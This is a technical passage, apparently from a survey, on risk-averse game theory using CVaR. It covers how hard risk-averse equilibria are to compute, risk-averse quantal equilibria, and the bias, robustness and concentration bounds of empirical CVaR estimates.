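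Gangwani and Sinha find an equilibrium by writing these conditions for every player and solving them together. Any solution is an exact equilibrium, because a strategy that meets a player's conditions is a best reply to the others. The combined problem is a multilinear complementarity program, whose expressions may multiply different unknowns but contain no squares or higher powers of any one unknown. Each player adds about two unknowns per sample and one per action.

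### Why the Lemke–Howson algorithm does not apply

The Lemke–Howson algorithm is the classic method for ordinary two-player games. In these games, each action's expected payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the inequalities describe a region with flat sides. The algorithm moves along the region's edges from corner to corner until every either-or condition holds.

With CVaR, the unknowns multiply each other even in a two-player game. The payoff r_k contains products of the two players' probabilities, and an action's risk-adjusted value contains products of λ_k and the opponent's probabilities. The region therefore has curved sides, so the algorithm has no straight edges to follow.

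Another sign of the difference is that a corner of a region with flat sides has rational coordinates if the payoffs are rational. Gangwani and Sinha construct a two-player game with two equally likely states in which this fails. Each player has two actions, chosen with probabilities x and y for the first action, and every profile has a mean payoff of 1/2. Each player wants to equalise the payoffs in the two states, which requires

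2xy + x − y − 1 = 0 for one player and 2xy − x + y − 1 = 0 for the other

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = y, and then 2x² = 1, so the only equilibrium has x = y = √2/2, about 0.707. Gangwani and Sinha use mean-semideviation in this example. The blended payoff with α up to 0.5 has the same equilibrium, because it also subtracts a multiple of the gap between the two states.

### What PPAD membership means

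PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by an argument about paths. The argument uses a huge network in which every point has at most one link in and one link out. A path that starts at a known point must end somewhere, and its end is a solution. The path can be exponentially long, which makes the solution hard to find.

Finding an approximate equilibrium of an ordinary game is PPAD-complete, which means that it is in the class PPAD and is as hard as any problem in it. Gangwani and Sinha prove in the latest version of their paper that the same is true of games with the blended payoff. A fast general method for either kind of game would therefore yield one for the other.

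The membership proof adds an adversary for each player, who chooses the probabilities of the samples within the permitted limits. The enlarged game has twice as many players, but each one's payoff is linear in that player's own choice, so existing results on approximate equilibria apply. The hardness proof uses games with a single sample, where CVaR equals the payoff itself, so every ordinary game is a special case.

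The problem of finding an exact equilibrium belongs to another complexity class, FIXP, which contains problems that amount to finding a fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic, maxima and minima. With three or more players, the problem is FIXP-complete, just as in ordinary games.

Membership in PPAD doesn't provide a practical algorithm. Gangwani and Sinha also prove that there is an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a short list of actions, with repeats allowed. Trying every such list takes quasi-polynomial time for a fixed tolerance, slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. But the lists are short only in very large games. For two players with 50 actions each, 500 samples, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires lists of about 90,000 entries.

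### How the methods perform

Gangwani and Sinha compared several methods on random two-player games with 5 to 50 actions per player and 30 to 500 samples. They used α = 0.05 and γ = 0.5 for the CVaR games, and they accepted a profile if no player could gain more than 0.01 by deviating.

The complementarity program, solved with the general-purpose solver PATH, stopped producing approximate equilibria as the games grew. Searching over small sets of actions found them but was among the slowest methods. Two faster methods also worked. One tried up to 1,000 random short-list strategies, with lists of at most eight actions, far shorter than the theorem's guarantee requires. The other was a gradient method, which improves the strategies in small steps.

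The gradient method smooths the kinks that the shortfalls create and reduces a measure of how far each player is from a best reply. It can estimate each step without bias from a random batch of payoff samples. In ordinary games it can also save time by sampling the players' actions, but with CVaR, sampling actions gives biased estimates. The shortfall is a nonlinear function of a player's expected payoff, so errors in estimating that payoff don't average out.

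Neither approach is reliable for larger problems. In games with 50 actions, up to 4,000 samples and payoffs from several different distributions, the random search found no approximate equilibrium, and the gradient method found one in fewer than half of the games.

### Risk-averse quantal equilibria

Another line of work makes computation easier by changing the players. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, add two terms to each player's objective. After conversion to payoffs, a player with mixed strategy x whose opponent plays y maximises

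min over p of { expected payoff of x against p + (1/τ)·D(p, y) } − ε·ν(x)

The first addition is an adversary who replaces the opponent's strategy y with p, a strategy that is worse for the player, and incurs a penalty for the distance D between them. A larger τ makes the penalty smaller and the player more cautious. The second addition, ν, is a penalty that is lowest when the player mixes evenly. It represents bounded rationality, meaning that people tend to choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. An equilibrium between such players is called a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

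Here the risk comes from the opponent's random choices, and the player averages over their own. This avoids the problem with applying CVaR to the whole lottery, where players also dislike their own randomising and an equilibrium may not exist.

Mazumdar and colleagues compute an equilibrium by treating the adversaries as players, which turns a two-player game into a four-player one. Each original player's payoff depends on their own adversary's choice p instead of the opponent's choice y, and the adversary's interests are directly opposed to the player's. The two original players affect each other only through the distance penalties, which don't contain the game's payoffs. Whether the four-player game is easy to solve therefore depends only on the penalties and on τ and ε.

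When the penalties satisfy a simple inequality, players can find the equilibrium with any no-regret learning rule, under which a player's average result approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. For example, let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and let ν be minus the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities. The inequality then becomes

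ε₁·ε₂·τ₁·τ₂ ≥ 1

If both players have τ = 10 and the same ε, then ε must be at least 0.1. As τ approaches 0, players stop being cautious and the required ε grows without limit. This is consistent with the hardness of ordinary games, because the easy cases exclude players who are close to maximising the mean.

Gangwani and Sinha's games don't become easier in this way, because their adversary changes the probabilities of the states and the two original players still affect each other directly through the payoffs. The theorem also doesn't cover CVaR applied to the opponent's strategy. It requires a penalty that changes gradually with y, but CVaR's penalty is zero while p stays within the cap of y/α and infinite beyond it.

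Mazumdar and colleagues also found parameter values, within the range where equilibria are easy to compute, that reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1 percent. This is weak evidence that people think the way the model describes, because the model has four adjustable numbers per game, while average play in a game between two players with two actions each consists of only two numbers.

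The 2024 paper also covers Markov games, in which the players' actions influence which game they face next, but only those with a fixed number of rounds. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) extends the approach to games without a final round. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, weaken the conditions on τ and ε and show that under these weaker conditions the equilibrium is unique and varies smoothly with the payoffs. From this they prove that a practical learning algorithm converges in games without a final round, whatever the payoffs. Their theory is for two players, though they expect it to extend to more.

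Three other papers from 2026 adapt the equilibrium to larger or different settings:

- *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (2026) treats very large populations. Its equilibrium for an infinite population is an approximate equilibrium for a finite one.
- *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) replaces tables of values with linear functions, for games with too many situations to list.
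- *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) includes a class of games in which the equilibrium strategies are normal distributions. Their means come from solving a simpler game.

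## Estimating CVaR from a sample

The solvers in the previous section treat K observed payoffs as if they were the true states. Empirical CVaR is the CVaR of this sample, with probability 1/K on each observation. It is quick to compute and approaches the true CVaR as K grows. But it is too high on average, and only about αK of the observations give the player much information about the tail.

### Computing empirical CVaR

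Let X₁, …, X_K be independent observations of a payoff. Putting them into the variational formula gives

empirical CVaR = max over z of { z − (1/(αK))·[max(0, z − X₁) + … + max(0, z − X_K)] }

*Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) uses the same formula for costs.

Sort the observations so that Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … ≤ Y_K, and let m be the whole part of αK. Since each observation has probability 1/K, the earlier rule for finitely many outcomes shows that the maximum equals

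(Y₁ + … + Y_m + (αK − m)·Y_{m+1}) / (αK)

*Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) gives this formula with the sign reversed. The formula averages the αK smallest observations, with a fractional weight on the last one when αK isn't whole. With K = 25 and α = 0.1, αK is 2.5, so the three smallest observations get weights 1, 1 and 0.5, and the player divides their weighted sum by 2.5.

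The computation takes three steps:

1. Compute αK and its whole part m.
2. Find the m smallest observations, and the next one if αK isn't whole.
3. Add the m smallest, add (αK − m) times the next one, and divide by αK.

Sorting the whole sample takes time proportional to K·log K. A selection algorithm, which separates the smallest observations without sorting the rest, takes time proportional to K.

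Some papers leave out the fractional weight. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, add up every observation at or beyond the estimated VaR and divide by αK. In payoff terms, with K = 25 and α = 0.1, this adds the two smallest observations and divides by 2.5. The weights total 0.8, so adding 50 to every payoff raises the estimate by only 40. Ties cause worse errors. If ten observations all equal 1 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 10 instead of 1. Prashanth and colleagues assume a continuous distribution, which rules out ties, but payoffs in games often take only a few values.

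### Why the estimate is too high on average

On average, the empirical CVaR is at least the true CVaR. Let z* be a best threshold for the true distribution. At z*, the expression maximized in the sample formula has an average of z* − (1/α)·E[max(0, z* − X)], which is the true CVaR. The empirical CVaR is the maximum of this expression over z, so in every sample it is at least the value at z*.

For example, suppose a payoff is 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, and α = 0.1. The true CVaR is 0.5. With K = 10, empirical CVaR is the smallest observation, which is 1 if the sample contains no zeros and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599. This is higher than the true CVaR because the estimate is already 0 when the sample contains one zero, and more zeros can't lower it further.

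| K | Average estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.490 |
| 20 | 0.547 | 0.392 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.213 |

The bias never increases with sample size. With K + 1 observations, the expression maximized over z is the average of K + 1 similar expressions, each leaving out a different observation. The maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima, so the expected estimate cannot rise when an observation is added.

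If the payoff has a smooth density f that is positive at the α-quantile q, the bias is about (1−α)/(2K·f(q)). When the density at q is low, observations near q are far apart, so the threshold can fit the noise more. Bartl and Eckstein (2024) prove in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* that the typical error can contain a term of the same form, L/K, where L bounds the slope of the quantile function near α. They note that earlier work had missed this term.

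The bias is of order 1/K, so as K grows it soon becomes smaller than the random error, which shrinks like 1/√K. For a payoff spread evenly between 0 and 1, with K = 100 and α = 0.1, the bias is 0.0045 and the standard deviation is 0.0186. The estimate of the blended payoff has γ times the bias of the CVaR estimate, because the sample mean is unbiased.

The bias makes a gamble look safer than it is, which is the wrong direction for a cautious player. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) describes Kim and Hardy's bootstrap correction. The method draws new samples from the observed one, with replacement, and computes the estimate on each. The average gap between these estimates and the original one indicates the size of the bias. But the corrected estimates still tend to understate risk, because resampling can't produce an extreme outcome that the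 sample doesn't contain. In the example with K = 10, about 60 percent of samples contain no zeros, so their resamples consist only of ones and the correction is zero.

### Consistency and the normal law

Empirical CVaR converges to the true CVaR with probability 1 as K grows, if the payoff has a finite mean. This follows from the bound |CVaR(X) − CVaR(Y)| ≤ (1/α)·E|X − Y|. When X and Y are matching quantiles of the sample and the true distribution, E|X − Y| goes to zero, so the error in CVaR does too. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, prove that the observations don't have to be independent, as long as the series is stationary and ergodic, meaning roughly that its behaviour doesn't drift and its long-run averages converge.

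For empirical VaR to converge, the quantile function must also be continuous at α, which empirical CVaR does not require (*Parametric measures of variability induced by risk measures*, 2020). In the example gamble, which has no unique 0.10-quantile, empirical VaR at α = 0.10 keeps switching between 40 and 100 however large the sample is, while empirical CVaR converges to −56.

If the quantile q is unique and the payoff has a finite variance, the error of empirical CVaR is approximately normal in large samples, with mean zero and variance

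Var[max(0, q − X)] / (α²K)

The population expression z − E[max(0, z − X)]/α is maximized at z = q, so a small error in the threshold barely changes its value. To a first approximation, empirical CVaR therefore equals q minus 1/α times the sample average of max(0, q − X), and the central limit theorem applies to that average. To the same approximation, knowing the true q would not reduce the variance.

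Earlier proofs required the payoff to have a smooth, positive density at q. *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall* (Zwingmann and Holzmann, 2016) requires only that the distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing there. Estimates of the quantile can then converge more slowly than 1/√K, but empirical CVaR still converges at that rate. *Statistical inference and hypotheses testing of risk averse stochastic programs* (Guigues, Krätschmer and Shapiro, 2016) shows that a unique quantile is also necessary for a normal limit.

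The sample size needed for the normal approximation to be accurate depends on the tail of the distribution. In simulations by Guigues and colleagues, the approximation was good at K = 20 for the optimal values of the risk-averse problems they studied. Dentcheva, Penev and Ruszczyński (2015), in *Statistical Estimation of Composite Risk Functionals and Risk Optimization Problems*, find that normal approximations are accurate when samples are large and tails aren't too heavy.

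Bartl and Eckstein tested a much heavier tail, a Pareto distribution of losses with barely finite variance. They drew a million samples of 3,250 observations each and estimated CVaR at α = 0.1. The true value, expressed as a loss, is about 5.2, but the largest estimate was 99, an error of about 94. Under the normal approximation, the largest error in a million samples would be a little over 2. Guarantees that hold at a finite K do not rely on this approximation.

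### How many observations count

The variance formula is easier to interpret after separating the tail from the rest. The tail is the worst fraction α of outcomes, including part of the outcome at q if it straddles the cut. Within the tail, q − X has mean q − CVaR, and its variance is the variance of the payoff in the tail. Outside the tail, max(0, q − X) is zero. Working out the variance from these facts gives

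Var[max(0, q − X)] / (α²K) = [tail variance + (1−α)·(q − CVaR)²] / (αK)

The first term is the variance of an average of αK draws from the tail. The second arises because the number of observations that fall in the tail is random. Both have αK in the denominator, so αK is the effective sample size, which is about 50 for a thousand observations at α = 0.05.

In the example gamble at α = 0.05, q is 40, the tail variance is 9,216, and the second term is 0.95·192² ≈ 35,021, which is nearly four fifths of the total variance. With K = 1,000, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 30, for a true CVaR of −152. The sample contains 40 losses of 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, and each additional loss lowers the estimate by 240/50 = 4.8. The standard deviation of the sample mean is only 1.9, so estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean would take about 250 times as many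 observations.

CVaR isn't always harder to estimate than the mean in absolute terms. For a payoff spread evenly between 0 and 1, q = α, and the variance formula gives

(α/3 − α²/4) / K

At α = 0.1 the variance of the CVaR estimate is about 0.031/K, compared with 0.083/K for the sample mean. The CVaR estimate varies less because the worst payoffs all lie between 0 and 0.1. Relative to the true value, however, it is less precise. With K = 1,000, its standard deviation is 11 percent of the true CVaR, while the sample mean's is 1.8 percent of the true mean.

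The table shows how many times as many observations the CVaR estimate needs to match the absolute precision of the sample mean, based on standard deviations that Bartl and Eckstein computed.

| Distribution of losses | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 21 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 22 | 178 |
| Exponential | 39 | 199 |

The normal distribution does much better than a factor of 1/α would suggest, because its tail is narrow.

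Gangwani and Sinha's solver tests had only 1.5 to 25 observations in the tail, so an exact equilibrium of such a sampled game may be a poor guide to the true game. Bartl and Eckstein say that purely sample-based methods must fail when α = 0.01 and K = 250, a case that can arise in finance and leaves about three observations in the tail. The alternative is to assume a shape for the tail. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, 2021) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the observations beyond a threshold. A threshold far out in the tail leaves few observations to fit, while one closer in makes the assumed shape less accurate.

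### When the quantile is not unique

The quantile is not unique when α equals the probability of getting some payoff or worse and there is a gap before the next possible payoff. In the two-state game, for example, each pair of single actions pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every number from 0 to 1 is a quantile at α = 0.5.

The true CVaR there is 0. With an even number of samples K, empirical CVaR is 0 if at least half the observations are 0, and positive otherwise. It is never too low, so its errors don't average out. The average estimate is about 0.4/√K, or 0.04 at K = 100, so the bias shrinks no faster than the random error.

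Guigues and colleagues give the limit for the general case. Let a and b be the lowest and highest quantiles. Using a as a fixed threshold gives one normally distributed error, and using b gives another. The error of empirical CVaR behaves like the larger of the two, since a payoff maximiser's formula takes the better threshold. On average the larger one is positive, by about

(b − a)·√((1−α)/(2παK))

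A confidence interval based on the normal distribution would then be centred too high, even in a very large sample. Moving α slightly away from the critical value restores the normal distribution, but only once K is large enough to distinguish the new α from the critical value.

### Sensitivity to a single observation

Because the effective sample is small, one observation can change the estimate a lot. Cont and colleagues measure this with a sensitivity function, which gives the effect of adding one observation x to a large sample, multiplied by the sample size. In payoff terms, the function for empirical CVaR is

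q − CVaR − (1/α)·max(0, q − x)

A single observation has the same effect on empirical CVaR wherever it falls above q, but below q the effect grows in proportion to the shortfall, without limit. If a player has 1,000 observations of the example gamble in their true proportions and adds one of −2,000, empirical CVaR at α = 0.05 falls from −152 to about −193, while empirical VaR stays at 40.

Cont and colleagues tested how sensitive these estimates are to outliers, using 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's portfolio of derivatives at α = 0.01. VaR corresponded to a loss of 8.9 million dollars and CVaR to a loss of 9.3 million. Adding a single loss of 20 million dollars increased the estimated CVaR loss by about 12 percent. The effect on VaR stays small however large the added loss is. A CVaR estimate from a normal distribution fitted to the data is also sensitive to outliers, since an outlier's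 effect then grows with the square of its size. On this portfolio, though, the sample-based CVaR estimate was more sensitive than the normal-based one over the range of losses they tried.

An estimator is robust if a small change in the true distribution causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates, for all large samples. By this definition, empirical VaR is robust when the quantile is unique, but empirical CVaR never is. Nor is the empirical estimator of any other coherent measure that averages quantiles with fixed weights, so no measure of that form gives a player both concavity and this kind of robustness. Averaging the quantiles between two levels, such as 0.001 and 0.05, gives a robust estimator, but the measure isn't coherent.

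### Whether the sensitivity is a fault

The definition of robustness depends on what counts as a small change in the payoff distribution. Cont and colleagues use the Lévy distance, under which moving a probability of 0.001 from a payoff of 100 to one of minus one billion counts as small. Krätschmer and colleagues object that a measure robust in this sense must be nearly insensitive to the tail, and they point to the financial crisis as evidence of the harm done by misjudging tails. They add that even the ordinary mean is not robust under this definition. In their view, robustness is a matter of degree, and they measure it with an index that runs from 0, for full sensitivity to the tail, to infinity, for robustness in the classical sense.

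CVaR is robust under a stricter notion of closeness, the Wasserstein distance. This distance between two distributions is the smallest possible average of |X − Y| over all ways of pairing their outcomes, so it depends on how far probability moves as well as how much. CVaR changes by at most 1/α times this distance. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that risk managers usually judge robustness by this kind of continuity. *Quantitative Statistical Robustness for Tail-Dependent Law Invariant Risk Measures* (2020) continues the work on risk measures that depend on the tail.

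Krätschmer and colleagues have the better argument for a player who wants to guard against disasters, because a measure that ignored a real loss of 2,000 would defeat the purpose of using CVaR. Their argument doesn't help if the −2,000 is a typing error. The estimate is the same in either case, so the player has to find out from another source whether the loss is real.

Bartl and Eckstein limit the effect of bad data by splitting the sample into blocks and computing empirical CVaR on each. They then take two values near the middle of the results, such as the 50th and 60th percentiles. If the estimate from the whole sample lies outside the range between these values, they replace it with the nearer one. One corrupted observation can spoil only one block, so the method tolerates a small proportion of false data, even if someone has chosen the false values to do the most harm. In the Pareto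 simulation its largest estimate was 7.8, compared with 99 for the ordinary method. Truncated estimators also aim to limit the effect of bad data, but do so by discarding extreme observations.

This protection can mislead a cautious player when real disasters are so rare that most blocks contain none, because the method pulls the estimate towards the middle blocks, which then look safe. Bartl and Eckstein report that the median block often understates the risk for this reason, so they sometimes use percentiles above the 50th for losses.

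## Error bounds for payoffs with known limits

The normal approximation describes the error of empirical CVaR only when the sample is large. If a player knows the lowest and highest possible payoffs, concentration bounds guarantee, at every sample size K, that the estimate lies within a stated distance of the true value with probability at least 1−δ.

All payoffs in this section lie between 0 and 1. For payoffs between a and b, every error scales by a factor of b − a. The example gamble has payoffs from −200 to 100, so an error of 0.1 here corresponds to an error of 30 for that gamble. The observations must be independent, and the player must have fixed the strategy before seeing them.

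Let C be the true CVaR and Ĉ the empirical CVaR. For a cautious player, overestimating C (Ĉ > C) is more dangerous than underestimating it, which mostly leads to missed opportunities.

### A bound from the distribution function

C is the maximum over z of G(z) = z + (1/α)·E[min(0, X − z)]. Ĉ is the maximum over z of Ĝ(z), which replaces the expectation with the sample average. The distribution function F(x) is the probability that the payoff is at most x, and F̂(x) is the share of observations that are at most x.

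1. If z* is a best threshold for G, then C − Ĉ ≤ G(z*) − Ĝ(z*), because Ĉ is at least Ĝ(z*). Swapping the two functions gives the matching inequality for Ĉ − C. So |Ĉ − C| is at most the largest gap between G and Ĝ at any z. Both functions peak at a quantile, so only values of z from 0 to 1 matter.
2. As x goes from 0 to 1, min(0, x − z) climbs from −z to 0 and then stays there. Its total variation, the total distance it moves up and down, is z, which is at most 1. The shortfall max(0, z − X) is the length of the stretch from X to z, so its mean is the integral of F from 0 to z. Therefore |G(z) − Ĝ(z)| = (1/α)·|∫₀^z (F̂(x) − F(x)) dx|, which is at most 1/α times the largest gap between F̂ and F.
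3. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality says that F̂ and F differ by more than ε somewhere with probability at most 2·exp(−2Kε²), whatever the distribution. This probability equals δ when ε = sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2K)).

With probability at least 1−δ, then,

|Ĉ − C| ≤ (1/α)·sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2K))

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved their inequality in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front of the exponential, and Massart showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2.

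With K = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, the largest gap between F̂ and F is at most 0.043, and dividing by 0.05 gives an error bound of 0.86. This bound is nearly useless, since two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. With fewer than about 740 observations, the bound exceeds 1. For the blended payoff, the factor 1/α becomes 1−γ+γ/α, because the same gap also limits the error of the sample mean. With γ = 0.5, the bound is 0.45.

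### Why the factor 1/α is too pessimistic

The DKW inequality allows the same gap of 0.043 everywhere in the distribution, including the tail. If a set of bad payoffs has probability 0.05, we expect 50 of them in a sample of 1,000, and the DKW inequality allows about 7 to 93. But the count has a standard deviation of only 6.9, so it lies between about 37 and 63 in 95 percent of samples.

The effective sample size of αK likewise suggests an error of order 1/sqrt(αK), while the DKW bound is of order 1/(α·sqrt(K)). At α = 0.05 the second is about 4.5 times the first. A better bound therefore has to use the fact that tail events are rare.

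### Underestimation needs only one threshold

Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. Suppose K independent values have variance at most σ² and none can exceed the mean by more than M. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, their average exceeds the mean by at most

sqrt(2σ² ln(1/δ)/K) + M·ln(1/δ)/(3K)

We apply this at the true α-quantile q. The true CVaR is C = q − (1/α)·E[W], where W = max(0, q − X) is the shortfall below q. The empirical CVaR Ĉ is at least Ĝ(q), which is q minus 1/α times the sample average of W. So C − Ĉ is at most 1/α times the amount by which the sample average of W exceeds E[W].

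The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, and it is positive only when X < q, which has probability at most α. Its variance is therefore at most α. Putting σ² = α and M = 1 into Bernstein's inequality and dividing by α gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

C − Ĉ ≤ sqrt(2 ln(1/δ)/(αK)) + ln(1/δ)/(3αK)

With K = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.37. The shortfall can't exceed q, so a player who knows q can also multiply the bound by q. For a payoff spread evenly between 0 and 1, q is 0.05 and the bound falls to 0.018.

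### Overestimation depends on every threshold

The argument at the true quantile doesn't work for overestimation, because Ĉ may come from a different threshold. Suppose a payoff is 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, and α = 0.05. The quantile and the true CVaR are both 0. No payoff falls below 0, so Ĝ(0) = 0 in every sample, which is correct. But if a sample of 1,000 contains only 40 zeros, the best threshold for the sample is 1, and the empirical CVaR is 1 − 40/50 = 0.2. About 8 percent of samples contain 40 or fewer zeros and so overestimate CVaR by at least 0.2.

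The overestimate Ĉ − C is at most Ĝ(ẑ) − G(ẑ), where ẑ is the best threshold for the sample. Because ẑ is chosen using the sample, it tends to be a threshold at which Ĝ happens to be high. Bernstein's inequality applies only to a threshold fixed in advance, so a proof has to bound the error at every threshold at once, as the DKW inequality does, or avoid thresholds. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) also bounds overestimates and underestimates separately for this reason, mostly for payoffs without known limits.

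### Bounds that use only the range of payoffs

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, was the first to publish bounds of this kind. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, restate them for losses. In payoff terms they are

- Ĉ − C ≤ sqrt(5 ln(3/δ)/(αK))
- C − Ĉ ≤ (1/α)·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2K))

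The bounds on overestimation and underestimation each hold with probability at least 1−δ, provided that payoffs have known lower and upper limits and a continuous distribution. With K = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.64 for overestimation and 0.77 for underestimation. They differ because Brown's bound on overestimation is tighter, while the bound on underestimation comes from an argument that also covers a broader class of risk measures. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the values, gives the same bound on underestimation when applied at the true quantile. Using Bernstein's inequality instead reduces that bound from 0.77 to 0.37.

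Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, give an intuition for why continuity helps. When the payoff distribution is continuous, CVaR is the mean of the payoffs at or below the quantile, so we can roughly treat empirical CVaR as an average of αK draws from the tail and apply Hoeffding's inequality. This argument fails when payoffs tie at the cutoff.

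Wang and Gao improved Brown's analysis in 2010. According to Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, their bounds have the correct dependence on α, with α inside the square root, but still need limits on both sides. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2019), in *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards*, prove a refined version with explicit constants. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and a whole number αK, it becomes

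P(|Ĉ − C| ≥ ε) ≤ 6·exp(−4αKε²/(10 + 3.2ε))

This bound covers both overestimates and underestimates, and with K = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05 the error is at most 0.53. However, Kagrecha and colleagues use the version of the estimator without a fractional weight. That version can be far off when observations tie, so their bound can hold only for distributions without ties.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound on both sides for every distribution between 0 and 1:

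|Ĉ − C| ≤ sqrt(3 ln(2/δ)/(αK)) + 15 ln(2/δ)/(αK)

The second term shrinks faster as K grows, but its large constant makes the bound exceed 1 at K = 1,000. The bound was needed to analyse a learning algorithm, where constants matter less than the dependence on α and K.

### A bound that adapts to the sample

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, also start from the DKW inequality but keep more of the information in the sample. Instead of multiplying the largest gap by 1/α, they compute the CVaR of the worst and the best distributions that the gap permits. Pariente and Indelman put the result in a readable form. Let ε = sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2K)), and let Ĉ_β be empirical CVaR at level β. In payoff terms there is a floor and a ceiling, each valid with probability at least 1−δ for δ up to 0.5:

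- C ≥ (1 − ε/α)·Ĉ_{α−ε}, if ε is below α
- C ≤ [(α+ε)·Ĉ_{α+ε} − ε·Ĉ_ε]/α, if α + ε is at most 1

The lower bound on CVaR is the CVaR of the sample after moving a probability of ε from the best observations to the lowest possible payoff, 0. The upper bound is the average of the next worst fraction α of the sample after removing the worst fraction ε.

Suppose the observations are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, but the player knows only that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With K = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, empirical CVaR is about 0.51, with a lower bound of 0.11 and an upper bound of 0.53. Brown's bounds fall below 0 and above 1, so they add nothing. The upper bound is close to the estimate because the worst observations in the sample don't differ much from one another. The lower bound is much further away because, with ε = 0.039, up to 3.9 percent of the probability could lie on payoffs that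 never appeared in the sample, including payoffs of 0.

*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects an error in the published paper, which works with losses. The paper claimed that its upper bound on CVaR doesn't depend on the largest possible loss, but the bound actually doesn't depend on the smallest. A player who wants a lower bound on the CVaR of their payoffs therefore needs to know the worst possible payoff but not the best. The other erratum fixes a formula that averaged the quantiles of the wrong tail. Thomas says this correction affects none of the later results.

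The Thomas–Learned-Miller floor has an advantage over Brown's bound when the best possible payoff is very high but rare. Brown's error grows with the whole range of possible payoffs, so if a payoff is nearly always below 1 but could reach 1,000, the error is 1,000 times larger than it would be if the maximum were 1. The floor stays the same in both cases.

Thomas and Learned-Miller prove that their upper bound is always tighter than Brown's. Neither lower bound is always tighter, because theirs can lie as much as (1/α)·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2K)) below Ĉ, while the gap for Brown's scales with only 1/√α. In their experiments, their lower bound was significantly tighter in most cases.

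Pariente and Indelman show that the same formulas apply to any two distributions whose distribution functions differ by at most ε. A player who can sample only from a simulator can therefore bound the CVaR of the real payoff, if the simulator's distribution function is known to be within ε of the real one.

### Turning CVaR into a plain average

Mhammedi and colleagues avoid thresholds by using the worst-case form of CVaR. Let Q be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of a payoff under the true distribution. Q is 1/α for payoffs below the quantile, 0 for payoffs above it, and between 0 and 1/α at the quantile. It has mean 1, and the mean of Q·X is C. If the factors in the sample averaged exactly 1, they would be permitted weights for the sample too, and Ĉ could not exceed the sample average of Q·X. In a real sample they average only approximately 1, so the proof has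 to account for the difference.

In payoff terms, their result is that with probability at least 1−2δ

Ĉ − C ≤ max{ sqrt(12(1−C)·ln(1/δ)/(5αK)), 3 ln(1/δ)/(αK) } + (1−C)·[ sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2αK)) + ln(1/δ)/(3αK) ]

This bound covers only overestimation, and it holds for every distribution between 0 and 1, including those with ties. Its main advantage is the factor 1−C, which is small when even the tail payoffs are close to the best possible. For 95 percent confidence, δ must be 0.025. With K = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.64 in the worst case, where C = 0, but only 0.24 if C = 0.9. A player can't use the formula directly because C is unknown, but Mhammedi and colleagues show how to rearrange it to use the estimate instead of C.

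One step of the proof uses too small a constant. For K = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, the step implies that the average factor differs from 1 by more than 0.193 in at most 5 percent of samples. But the number of tail observations differs from 50 by 10 or more in about 17 percent of samples, and a difference of 10 moves the average factor by 0.2. The theorem is still correct, because a shorter proof using the same idea gives a smaller bound.

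Let S be the average of Q in the sample. There are two cases.

- If S < 1, use the weights Q/K and put the missing weight on other observations, which is possible without breaking the cap. No payoff exceeds 1, so the added weight can't lower the weighted average of 1 − X. Therefore 1 − Ĉ is at least the sample average of Q·(1 − X), which has mean 1 − C.
- If S ≥ 1, divide the weights by S. Ĉ − C is then at most 1/S times the sample average of Q·(X − C), which has mean 0.

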